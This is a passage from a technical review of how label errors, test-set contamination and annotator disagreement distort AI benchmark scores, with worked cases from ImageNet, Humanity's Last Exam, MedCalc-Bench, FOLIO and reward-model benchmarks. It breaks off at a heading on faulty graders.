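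Memorisation can also be tested without wrong labels. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it, since its exact wording can't be worked out from the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded considerably more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions. Searching the web for leaked questions misses much of this memorisation. For science and technical questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that the rate of leaked questions detected by search was about 38 percentage points lower than the rate of memorisation shown by models' behaviour.

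Small leaks of test data into training data are hard to detect. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) reports that detectors are nearly perfect for items that appear many times in the training data and poor for items that appear rarely. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector that reads a model's internal activity and scored 54.0 for text seen once and 51.9 for text seen twice, where 50 is chance. Yet *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that training on a single copy of the test set lowered a model's prediction error on it below the lowest level that clean training could reach. A leak too small to detect may therefore still affect a score, though the models in that experiment were tiny by current standards and the threshold may differ for large ones.

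Benchmark designers can make leaks easier to prove. *Excess Separability* recommends publishing a canary, a unique string that marks copies of the test, and keeping a random share of the items private for comparison. If a model does better on the published items than on the private ones, a leak is the likely reason. Without the random split, a lower score on new questions might only mean that they are harder or different. Some researchers have explained drops on remade versions of older benchmarks this way. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination, and a private test set deals with only one of them.

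### Labels written by a related model

Language models now write or check many answer keys. If the model under test comes from the same family as the labelling model, or was trained on its output, both may make the same mistakes. RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that judge answers, takes its factual labels only from items on which two language-model judges agree. This rule removes mistakes that only one judge makes but keeps those that both make.

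Models from different developers can share biases. Philippov and colleagues measured agreement on 307 contested words with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.79, but with the lexicographers at only 0.55. The researchers took the higher figure as a sign of shared biases, not as evidence that the models were right. An answer key written by any of the three would therefore probably raise the scores of the other two.

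People can check for this by answering a random sample of the items without seeing the labels. If models related to the labelling model repeat its errors more often than unrelated models of similar accuracy do, the relationship is the likely cause. A second labelling model is a weaker check. When Philippov and colleagues had Google's open model Gemma 4 relabel the same training text, it disagreed with 21.9% of the old labels, compared with 21.3% for GPT-5.5, and in much the same places. This overlap could have come from bad labels or from a bias shared by both models. The retrained systems gave better evidence of bad labels, because they did better against test labels that people had written before either model existed.

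### Items that mislead people and models alike

Some items would mislead even a model that had learned nothing from the labellers. In a sentence about someone who "boiled down a 180-page negotiation text", the earlier annotators and all three of those frontier models labelled "negotiation" as the talks, while three lexicographers, working separately, labelled it as the activity of negotiating. The distinction is so fine that the definition is arguably unsettled, but by the lexicographers' standard the models and the earlier annotators made the same mistake.

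The people who check labels can be misled too. One ImageNet photograph of a camel spider was labeled "tick". The classifier proposed "scorpion", and the crowd workers agreed. In Northcutt and colleagues' comparison, crowd workers said neither label was right for 6.4% of flagged photographs, while experts said so for 10.6% of the same photographs.

The sign of a misleading item is that non-experts seeing it for the first time and models from different developers all give the same wrong answer, while specialists with enough time do not. Searching for leaks won't reveal such items, and neither will a new test set if the same kind of people label the same kind of item at the same speed.

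### A reward model that agreed with detected errors

Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels in the answers that 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, gave to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) ask which answer to a request is better. The other three contain factual questions: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and of MATH (competition problems). Six of the models were reward models, which developers use in training chatbots to score answers by how good people would find them.

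The method, item response theory, comes from the study of human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and models the chance that its answer matches the label on a particular item as

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*)/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, *c* is the floor for very weak models and *d* is the ceiling for very strong ones. On a correctly labelled item, stronger models match the label more often. On a mislabelled item they usually match it less often. Land and Bikel estimated the abilities from items that behaved normally and then fitted every item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. They flagged the 874 items for which the second fit was better. GPT-5.4, weighing arguments from other models, judged 95% of the top 200 to be mislabelled, leaving aside items with no single best answer.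 Land and Bikel also read the strongest cases themselves.

This method cannot distinguish a wrong label that strong models repeat from a correct one. It can also flag correct labels, as it did for six GPQA questions that experts had validated, apparently because strong models had converged on a tempting wrong option. The method is therefore poor at finding mistakes that all models share, but good at identifying one model that behaves unlike the rest.

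Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, a reward model near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the four benchmarks that compare answers, against 38% for its peers. On the factual benchmarks, no reward model stood out. If the flagged labels are all wrong, Skywork's recovery rate is at most 22%, so these errors raise its score. On a two-option benchmark with 5% of labels wrong, a model with these rates would gain 2.8 points from the errors, while a typical peer would lose 1.2.

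Contamination is an obvious possible explanation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources and training on 26 million of them, with people labelling a small part and language models labelling most of the rest. The benchmarks draw on some of the same public material, so the training data could include test items. But the developers may instead have used benchmark scores to tune their data and choose between versions of the model, which Land and Bikel consider equally plausible. Or the training pairs may follow the same flawed labelling rules as the benchmarks, so that the model learned the rules without seeing any test item.

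The developer has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot search it for test items. Researchers could instead test the model on new pairs made by RM-Bench's rules. Its agreement with wrong labels should fall to its peers' level if it had memorised particular items, and stay high if it had learned the rule. For now, the 78% is strong evidence that the model repeats label errors, but only a reason to suspect contamination.

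### What a score above the ceiling proves

There is a cruder test that needs only the raw score and the label error rate. As with the Tamil benchmark, a score above the ceiling of 1 − *e* means that the model repeated some wrong labels, and the size of the excess gives a minimum repeat rate:

*s* ≥ (raw score − (1 − *e*))/*e*.

If 8% of labels are wrong and a model scores 95%, it has matched wrong labels on at least 3% of the items, which is at least 37.5% of the wrong labels. Independent mistakes can raise a score above the 92% ceiling only by luck, so a clear excess points to one of the causes above, but doesn't show which. It also doesn't prove that the score is too high, since the model could have given the true answers on the other 62.5% of the mislabeled items. A score below the ceiling doesn't show whether a model repeats label errors, since a model that scores 90% could have repeated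 every wrong label or none.

The result depends heavily on *e*, which researchers usually have to estimate. For a raw score of 95%, the minimum repeat rate changes as follows.

| Label error rate | Minimum repeat rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
| 6% | 17% |
| 8% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 13% | 62% |

Suppose the 8% comes from an audit of 200 randomly chosen items, of which 16 had wrong labels. The 95% interval for *e* runs from about 5% to 13%, which covers the table's whole range, so we can't conclude from this audit that the model repeated any errors. An audit of 1,000 items that found 80 wrong labels would narrow the interval to between 6.5% and 9.9%. Even if *e* were 6.5%, the model would have to have repeated 23% of the errors.

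Underestimating *e* is safe here because it raises the ceiling and makes the test harder to trigger, but overestimating it can produce false evidence of repeated errors. On ImageNet, an error rate of 20% would mean that any model scoring 85% had repeated at least a quarter of the wrong labels. But leaving out the photographs whose label was correct but incomplete lowers the rate to about 10%, which puts a score of 85% below the ceiling, so it is no longer evidence of repeated errors. Auditors can also inflate *e* by rejecting correct labels. If they had done so for three of the eight points of error in the first example, the true *e* would be 5% and the evidence of repeated errors would disappear.

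## How majority-vote labels hide disagreement

Researchers choose many benchmark labels by asking several annotators about each item and keeping the most common answer, known as the majority label. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the answer key records "toxic". A model that outputs "toxic" then gets full marks although it agrees with only 60% of the annotators, and this can happen even when no label is wrong.

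The strongest published case that benchmark scores are too high concerns items that annotators disagree about. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that scores for detecting toxic comments or misinformation look high because majority voting removes dissent from the labels before anyone tests the model. They cite a study in which annotators coded 24,000 tweets for hate speech. Agreement was 92% overall, but most of it was on tweets that few or no annotators considered hate speech. A majority saw hate speech in only 5% of the tweets, and everyone saw it in only 1.3%.

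### Separating opinions from slips

Annotators sometimes disagree only because one of them misread a comment, pressed the wrong button or wavered. To remove these slips while keeping real differences of opinion, Gordon and colleagues defined a person's *primary label* as the answer that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers. They then estimated how often people's answers differ from their primary labels.

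Their main data set comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and contains 1.8 million online comments. Four to ten annotators judged each comment, and the data include 100,696 annotations from people who judged the same comment more than once. If an annotator departs from the primary label with probability *w*, two answers differ whenever exactly one of them is a departure, so

share of repeats that differ = 2*w*(1 − *w*).

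People waver more on borderline comments, so Gordon and colleagues estimated *w* separately for different levels of disagreement. For comments like the six-out-of-ten one, 29.1% of repeats differed, so *w* is 17.6%.

If a share *q* of the answers to a comment are "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

*q\** = (*q* − *w*)/(1 − 2*w*),

with negative values set to zero. For the six-out-of-ten comment this is 0.424/0.648, or 65%. (The paper's worked example prints 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% to discard. Discarding the 18% leaves 66% toxic, so the discrepancy hardly matters.) Removing the slips makes the majority bigger, but about a third of people still disagree with it. Finally, Gordon and colleagues drew ten labels per comment from these estimated opinions and scored the model against all ten.

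### The fall from .95 to .73

The headline result uses ROC AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

The best published model on the Jigsaw data scored .95 against majority labels. Gordon and colleagues then tested an "oracle", an imaginary model that always outputs the majority label and so scores a perfect 1 on the ordinary test. It scored .734 against individual opinions. In the abstract, they describe performance as "corrected from .95 to .73", but .95 is the published model's score and .73 is the oracle's. A real model, built to a popular design from a public competition, scored .973 against majority labels and .726 against individual opinions. The second score is almost as high as the oracle's, so better prediction of the majority label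 would barely have raised it.

Gordon and colleagues ran the oracle on four other tasks.

| Task | Measure | Oracle's score against individual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | .734 |
| Toxic comments | Precision | .774 |
| Toxic comments | Recall | .494 |
| Credibility of climate articles | Accuracy | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy | 91.1% |
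| Word senses | Accuracy | 99.7% |

They concluded that disagreement severely limits social tasks and barely affects classic ones such as object recognition. The claim about classic tasks is clearly true for word senses. Object recognition lost nine points, which is small compared with the 37 points lost on credibility (a data set of only 50 articles) but not negligible.

The contrast with toxicity is also weaker than it looks, because the rows use different measures. The oracle gives only two scores, so its ROC AUC is the average of its recall and its specificity. Since its recall is .494, its specificity must be about .974. From these figures and its precision, one can calculate that the oracle agrees with about 90% of all individual opinions on toxicity, much the same as for object recognition, so people do not reject a quarter of its decisions. Its recall is low because half of the opinions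 that a comment is toxic are about comments that the majority found acceptable, which is a serious problem for a platform whose users complain about what it leaves up.

The oracle's ROC AUC of .734 is also not an upper limit, although Gordon and colleagues call the oracle's scores the highest that any classifier could achieve. Their claim holds for accuracy, where the model must give one answer for each comment, but ROC AUC depends on how the model ranks the comments. Suppose 5% of people find each of 900 comments toxic, and 40% find each of another 100 toxic. The majority label is "not toxic" every time, so the oracle scores .5. A model that ranks the 100 above the 900 scores .70. Gordon and colleagues would reply that a platform must either remove a comment or leave it, which is a good reason to prefer precision and recall to ROC AUC here.

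The method probably also leaves in some slips. For 577 comments, some annotators had answered at least three times, so Gordon and colleagues could see their usual answers. The adjustment brought the ROC AUC only 35.5% closer to the value calculated from those answers. Estimating *w* from the answers of similar annotators put the oracle at .806 instead of .734. The fall is large with either estimate, but its size isn't reliable to two decimal places.

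### Skin conditions and uncertain diagnoses

No laboratory test can settle whether a comment is toxic, but medical questions often have a factual answer. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023; revised version in *Medical Image Analysis*, 2025), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues argued that ignoring disagreement makes scores too high in medicine as well. Their task was to identify which of 419 skin conditions a patient has from three photographs taken with consumer cameras.

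For each patient, several dermatologists rank the conditions they think possible. The usual procedure gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 point for each second place and 1/3 point for each third place. Tied conditions share the points. The condition with the most points becomes the label.

In one case reviewed by six dermatologists, haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, gets 2.83 points and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, gets 2.33, so the label is haemangioma. Researchers often score these models by *top-3 accuracy*, which counts a case as correct if the label is among the model's three best guesses. A model that lists haemangioma counts as correct on this case even if it leaves out melanoma.

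Stutz and colleagues instead treat the rankings as evidence about how plausible each condition is. They tried two statistical models of the annotators, each of which produces many sets of plausibilities, λ, that fit the rankings, *b*. The simpler one draws λ from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over lists of proportions) around the usual point totals. The other, Plackett–Luce, assumes that a dermatologist picks conditions one at a time, and that each condition's chance of being picked is proportional to its plausibility. Both models have a reliability setting for how much to trust the annotators. In the simpler model, it works like the number of annotators, and higher values make λ vary less.

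The new measure replaces the single label with all these possibilities:

uncertainty-adjusted top-*k* accuracy = the average, over patients, of P(the most plausible condition under λ is among the model's *k* guesses, given *b*).

For the patient above, the model that leaves out melanoma scores 0.70 under Plackett–Luce and 0.52 under the simpler statistical model. Another model that lists both conditions scores 1.00 and 0.99. The measure lowers scores partly because it assumes that, once the dermatologists' rankings are known, the model's answer provides no further evidence about the correct diagnosis.

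For at least a quarter of patients, the rankings left real doubt about the top condition. Stutz and colleagues found that scoring against a single label "typically" overestimated performance, and in their abstract they write "severely". They plot the overestimate as curves instead of giving a single number because it depends on the reliability setting, which represents how much the annotators are trusted. With unlimited trust, the overestimate is zero by definition, and they say that the right setting is generally unclear. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that single labels inflate scores than of how much they do.

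They also report a different quantity, the spread in one model's top-3 accuracy across 1,000 draws of the plausibilities. With the reliability fixed at a medium value, accuracy differed by up to four points between the best and worst draws. Ordinary error bars and some formal guarantees leave this uncertainty out. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, studied systems that output a set of diagnoses large enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases. When they used voted labels to set that share at 72%, the sets fell short of it by 10% on average when checked against the experts' own annotations.

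Two dermatologists reviewed the least certain cases with the researchers and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive pictures, and only a little to annotators' mistakes. Even a careful new panel would therefore probably disagree about the same photographs.

Disagreement also makes low scores hard to interpret. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports that a model's top-3 accuracy on one clinical data set was 82% when all three dermatologists on a panel agreed, 75% when two agreed and 63% when all three differed. Dermatologists' scores fell from 92% to 62% across the same groups. The patients in the last group may be harder to diagnose, or their labels may be worse, and the scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

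### Majority verdicts that a second crowd did not repeat

Researchers take votes because they expect the majority to be more reliable than any one voter, but the gain depends on how accurate the voters are. If five people vote independently and each is right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 68% of the time, and if they are guessing between two answers, voting doesn't improve accuracy.

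Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, put majority labels to the test by having new crowd workers repeat Northcutt and colleagues' five-person votes on whether flagged labels were right, for nine of the ten test sets. They compared the new verdicts with the old ones using Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (1 − observed agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also ran a small pilot with better-qualified workers, who labelled about 100 items per test set twice over. The table gives six of the nine sets.

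| Test set | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | α | α with better-qualified workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 76.3% | 74.2% | 0.075 | 0.306 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 64.8% | 62.0% | 0.074 | 0.644 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 59.0% | 55.9% | 0.071 | 0.379 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 82.5% | 71.7% | 0.384 | 0.457 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 71.8% | 50.2% | 0.435 | 0.444 |
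| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 87.2% | 69.3% | 0.582 | 0.756 |

For the three text sets, the original α was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so one crowd's majority label was almost no help in predicting another's. The six image sets had higher values, but all were below 0.6, a common minimum for reliable data.

The flagged items were probably among the hardest, so this result doesn't apply to the whole test sets. Wong and colleagues also didn't repeat the original labeling exactly. They left out the example items that some of the original workers had seen, and on ImageNet, agreement between individual workers dropped from 0.474 to 0.224.

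Still, the result weakens part of Northcutt and colleagues' evidence. A second crowd might well produce similar estimated error rates for the text sets, since two crowds can reject the same share of labels while choosing different items. But correcting an answer key requires knowing which labels are wrong, and the crowds couldn't reliably identify them for these items. A repeatable rate could also reflect the workers' habits more than the quality of the labels.

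The better-qualified workers raised α on all nine sets, and to above 0.6 on four of those sets. On Amazon reviews it rose from 0.074 to 0.644. Much of the original disagreement about whether a review was positive seems to have come from poor work rather than differing opinions, though 100 items is a small sample. Adjusting a score for disagreement risks counting these errors as real differences of opinion. Gordon and colleagues' repeat annotations only partly guard against this, because a person who misunderstands the instructions will give the same wrong answer both times.

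### Agreement with people is a different target

Gordon and colleagues openly change the question from what share of the labels agrees with a classifier to what share of the population does. A model that scores .95 may still predict the majority view very well, and their results don't show otherwise. The drop to .73 shows that the original score was inflated only if .95 was read as a measure of how well the model satisfies individual people.

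The choice of question can even reverse the gap. Suppose five randomly chosen people vote on a label, and the model always gives the answer most of the population would give.

| Share of the population that calls the comment toxic | Chance that the model matches the label | Does the model give the majority view? | Chance that a random person agrees with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | Yes | 60% |
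| 75% | 90% | Yes | 75% |
| 90% | 99% | Yes | 90% |

The raw score is too low as a measure of how often the model gives the majority view, because a small panel sometimes votes the other way by chance. On a comment that splits the population 60 to 40, two panels of five would produce different labels 43% of the time, even if nobody made a mistake. The same score is too high as a measure of how often a random person would agree with the model.

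*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that scores can be too low when labels are very uncertain, because even an expert cannot score well and may look no better than someone labelling at random. It cites Stutz and colleagues' finding that scores can be too optimistic as part of the same problem. The two findings are compatible, since uncertain labels can obscure real skill and a high score can still be less certain than it looks if those labels are treated as certain.

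For questions of fact, scores should measure correctness rather than agreement with annotators. A model that correctly diagnoses a melanoma is right even if most dermatologists disagree, because their votes are only evidence. Suppose melanoma and a harmless mole are equally likely beforehand, and five dermatologists are each right 80% of the time, independently. A vote of three to two for melanoma then makes it 80% likely. Scoring by agreement would give a model that answers "melanoma" 0.6 points. An uncertainty-adjusted score could give it 0.8, if the reliability setting were right, and scoring against a conclusive biopsy would give it 1 or 0.

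Stutz and colleagues' result is better evidence of inflated scores than Gordon and colleagues' because it keeps the assumption that each patient has one best answer and measures how certain the label is. But that answer is the condition that dermatologists would find most plausible, as estimated from their rankings, and a biopsy may contradict it. If nearly all dermatologists mistook an early melanoma for a mole in a photograph, the adjusted score would reward a model for making the same mistake.

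Some questions of fact have no conclusive test. *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026) discusses endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict, and even experts tend to report how strongly they suspect the disease. The paper suggests recording a probability as the label. That seems right when the doubt comes from the tests, though the diagnosis is still a question of fact.

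Someone has to decide what a toxicity label should measure: whether a comment breaks a platform's written rules, what most users think of it, or how many users would object to it. The first is closer to a matter of fact, but in one study that Gordon and colleagues cite, expert moderators of a Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of the posts they removed. The other two also require choosing whose opinions count. Gordon and colleagues give every annotator one vote. They acknowledge that this disadvantages minorities and that annotators may not resemble the product's users.

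### If every answer key is constructed

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that every answer key, usually called "ground truth", results from decisions about what to observe, which categories to use and who assigns them. This applies even to questions of fact, they say, and other decisions would have produced a different key.

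Two examples come from Mars. One research team labelled an impact crater "fresh" only if an earlier image showed the same ground without it, so it labelled recent craters with no earlier image as not fresh. Another team's model sorted the surface into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. After the team merged the types into five, a new model reached 92%. Whether 14 types or five is the right choice depends on what the labels are for, such as choosing a landing site for a rover. The second model had an easier task, so its 92% isn't an inflated version of the 74%.

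Högberg and colleagues conclude that an answer key has only "situated reliability", meaning that people can rely on it only in a given context. They ask researchers to document their choices and to test models against several keys for the same task. They argue that no amount of data removes those choices, and that experts are not neutral instruments because they disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements.

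Their examples support this advice, but they don't show that an answer key can't be right or wrong. Högberg and colleagues write that some "genuinely fresh" craters probably received the wrong label, which makes sense only if there is a fact about a crater's age. The same goes for their example of a well-known mushroom data set, whose makers cautiously recorded species of unknown edibility as poisonous, though the label didn't determine whether those species were poisonous.

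True accuracy therefore still has a meaning, but only relative to a stated definition of the true answer, as with Hand's loan defaulters. Suppose a crater formed recently, but no earlier and later images bracket its formation. The label "not fresh" is wrong if "fresh" means recently formed, but correct if it means that such images exist. For a skin lesion, benchmark designers could define the true answer as the biopsy result. For a toxic comment, they could define it as the verdict of most users of a particular site, or report the share of users who agree without choosing a single true answer. A model's true accuracy on a benchmark can differ between definitions, so the same raw score may be too high under one and too low under another.

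## What happened to scores when benchmarks were corrected

When researchers correct a benchmark and score the same models again, the scores nearly always go up, by anything from almost nothing to more than 30 points. Correcting wrong labels accounts for only part of the increase, because the same projects often also rewrote unclear questions, accepted a second valid answer, dropped unusable questions or replaced a faulty grader.

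### ImageNet in 2020 and 2026

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) re-checked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The original annotators had looked at one proposed class at a time and said whether the photograph showed it. With no other class to compare, "passenger car" seems a fair label for a school bus, and "quill" for a feather boa. Each photograph also had only one label, even if it showed several things.

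Six models proposed new labels for every photograph. If all of them agreed with the original label, which happened about half the time, the team kept that label. For the other 24,889 photographs, five crowd workers judged which of the proposed labels applied, and the team combined their answers with Dawid and Skene's method. The team then dropped 3,163 photographs left with no label. On the rest, a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any accepted label.

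All 30 models scored higher on the new labels. In these 2020 tests, AlexNet rose from 56.4% to 62.9%, ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 82.9%, and NoisyStudent-L2, the best single model, from 88.4% to 90.6%. The original labels, scored as if they were a model's answers, got 90.0%, slightly less than NoisyStudent-L2. About one original label in ten was therefore wrong by the new standard.

The best models gained least from the new labels. Among the weaker half of models, each extra point on the original labels went with an extra 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half. Beyer and colleagues think the newer models had learned which of several valid labels the annotators tended to record. For example, more than three quarters of the photographs that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. On the photographs labelled "desktop computer", a model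 that picked a valid label at random would match the recorded one about 30% of the time, but NoisyStudent matched it 71% of the time. Matching the recorded label lets a model avoid being marked wrong for naming the monitor, as other models are, but it doesn't make the raw score exceed true accuracy, because the answer is correct under both sets of labels.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set from scratch. Seven annotators trained by the team worked with suggestions from models and revised the class definitions as they went. They rejected about 12% of the original labels, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any ImageNet class. The team left these photographs out when scoring models. On the other 48,114, GPT-5.4's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6% with the new labels, while the score of EVA-02,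 a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 91.33% to 91.38%.

The published breakdown shows why EVA-02's score hardly changed. The original label is wrong on 4,150 of these photographs, or 8.6%. EVA-02 gave a valid answer on 34% of them, which alone would have raised its score by 2.9 points. The score rose by only 0.05, so the model must have lost nearly as much on photographs where it had matched the wrong label, and these must be at least a third of the 4,150. Its raw score is about right because the two effects cancel. GPT-5.4 gave a valid answer on 44% of the mislabelled photographs, which accounts for 3.8 points, but its score rose by 5.1. At least 1.3 points therefore came from photographs whose label was correct but incomplete, where the model had named something else in the picture.

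Volkov and colleagues found the same division across the ten models they tested. The three general-purpose multimodal models gained 5 to 6 points, and the four classifiers trained with ImageNet's labels gained 1.2 or less. We would expect this if models learn a data set's mistakes from its training data. The annotators weren't experts on animal species, and the models' suggestions may have swayed them, so some of the new labels are probably wrong too.

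### Wrong answers in tests of language models

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) examines four data sets in which a model decides whether a text is consistent with its source. An ensemble of language models flagged labels it disagreed with, and the researchers re-checked them. The 2024 version of the paper puts the label error rate at 6% to 21% and reports that models may perform up to 15% better than their raw scores suggest. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, it was right over two thirds of the time. That is accurate enough for choosing which labels to re-check, but automatically changing every label flagged with that confidence would replace many correct ones.

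The clearest before-and-after figures for frontier models come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an early estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading. It adds that HLE's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

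For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then checked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers decided which questions to pass. They passed only 641 unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for faulty questions, and the reviewers certified 1,170 revised versions. They couldn't resolve the remaining 689.

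Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The question or answer changed in 624 cases, a quarter of the exam. On the text-only questions among these, GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5%. On the full text-only set it went from 33.4% to 43.3%, and the other six models also gained about 8 to 11 points. (For DeepSeek-V3.2 the paper gives a gain of 11.5 points in its results table and 10.8 in its text.)

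About 90% of the faults that Zhai and colleagues recorded in the benchmark's answers were plain errors rather than ambiguity or bad formatting, so most of the rise in scores probably comes from fixing wrong labels. But some of it comes from rewritten questions. A model that failed a question with missing information and then solved the completed version has answered a different question, and its accuracy on the original could not be measured. Both lead authors work at Alibaba, which makes one of the tested models, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. That model gained 8.2 points, less than most of its rivals, so the corrections don't seem to have favoured it.

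The share of wrong labels can be much higher when the answer is a formal expression. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two data sets for translating English sentences into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements with "for all" and "there exists". Two reviewers trained in logic each examined half of the items, then checked the other's half. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of FOLIO's 275 validation items and in 42 of the first 100 test items in MALLS. They disagreed on whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion.

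With the corrected formulas, Gemma 4 31B's score on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 47.5% to 58.5%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 48.4% to 61.5%. These gains overstate the effect of correcting the labels, because the reviewers also corrected the list of required logical symbols in each model's instructions.

Gemma's raw score on MALLS was 66%, although only 58 of the 100 formulas were correct, so it must have matched at least eight of the 42 wrong ones. Its score rose to 86% when the formulas were corrected. A raw score can therefore exceed the ceiling of 1 − *e* (58% here) and still be 20 points too low.

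GPT-4o-mini gained 19 points when MALLS was corrected, about as much as Gemma and more than Qwen. GPT-4 generated the formulas in MALLS, so a related model from the same developer might have shared its mistakes and lost points when they were corrected. Any mistakes GPT-4o-mini did share were too few to outweigh its gains from the correction.

### A clinical benchmark re-checked by physicians

MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical risk score, also has labels that older language models helped write. GPT-3.5 matched patients to questions, GPT-4 extracted the facts, and a script did the arithmetic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports mistakes at every stage. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. One script counted part of the Glasgow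 Coma Scale twice, and one question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked each of the 1,047 test labels for errors in five separate runs, and at least four of the runs flagged the same label in 26.6% of cases. Another five runs calculated each answer without seeing the label, and reached sufficient agreement on 887 items. For 286 of these, the runs either gave an answer that differed from the label by more than 5% or marked the answer as impossible to calculate from the notes. The team therefore estimates that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or impossible to compute.

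Three physicians then worked out answers for 50 of the most disputed items, with one physician per item. The original labels matched the physician's answer on 10 items and the new labels on 37. This is strong evidence that the new labels are better on disputed items, though they still differed from the physician's answer on 13. The two rounds of model checking produced similar error rates, but they used the same model, so both could reflect the same misreadings of a scoring rule.

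In February 2026, Ye and colleagues scored four frontier models on the 887 items. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new labels. About 32% of the labels had changed, so the models must have given the new answer on roughly half or more of the changed items. Few of the reference answers came from a physician, so scores may have risen partly because the models agreed with Gemini, rather than because their answers were correct.

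Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, independently found and fixed more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. The same paper reports that giving two GLM models the formula during the test raised their scores from about 52% to between 81% and 85%, so that increase doesn't measure label error.

Scores also rose in two model-run audits of other kinds of question. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 examined the answer keys of 612 medical questions without seeing any model's answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key it rejected. After the researchers removed the 125 questions whose keys failed both reviews, all twelve models gained two to three points. Agreement among models doesn't prove a key wrong. On 94 questions, no model's answer matched the key and at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer, but only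 59 of those keys failed review.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot answers, each pair labelled with the one people preferred. On pairs with confirmed label errors, models with alignment training preferred the answer that the label rejected 73% to 83% of the time. With two options, that share is the recovery rate. If 10% of such a test's labels were wrong in this way, the models' raw scores would be 4.6 to 6.6 points too low. But which answer is better is partly a matter of opinion. Of the 191 label errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed, at least two of three judging models recognised 118, and all three recognised only 38. Where all three recognised the error, the models under test disagreed with the label more often, 87% to 95% of the time.

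### Faulty graders

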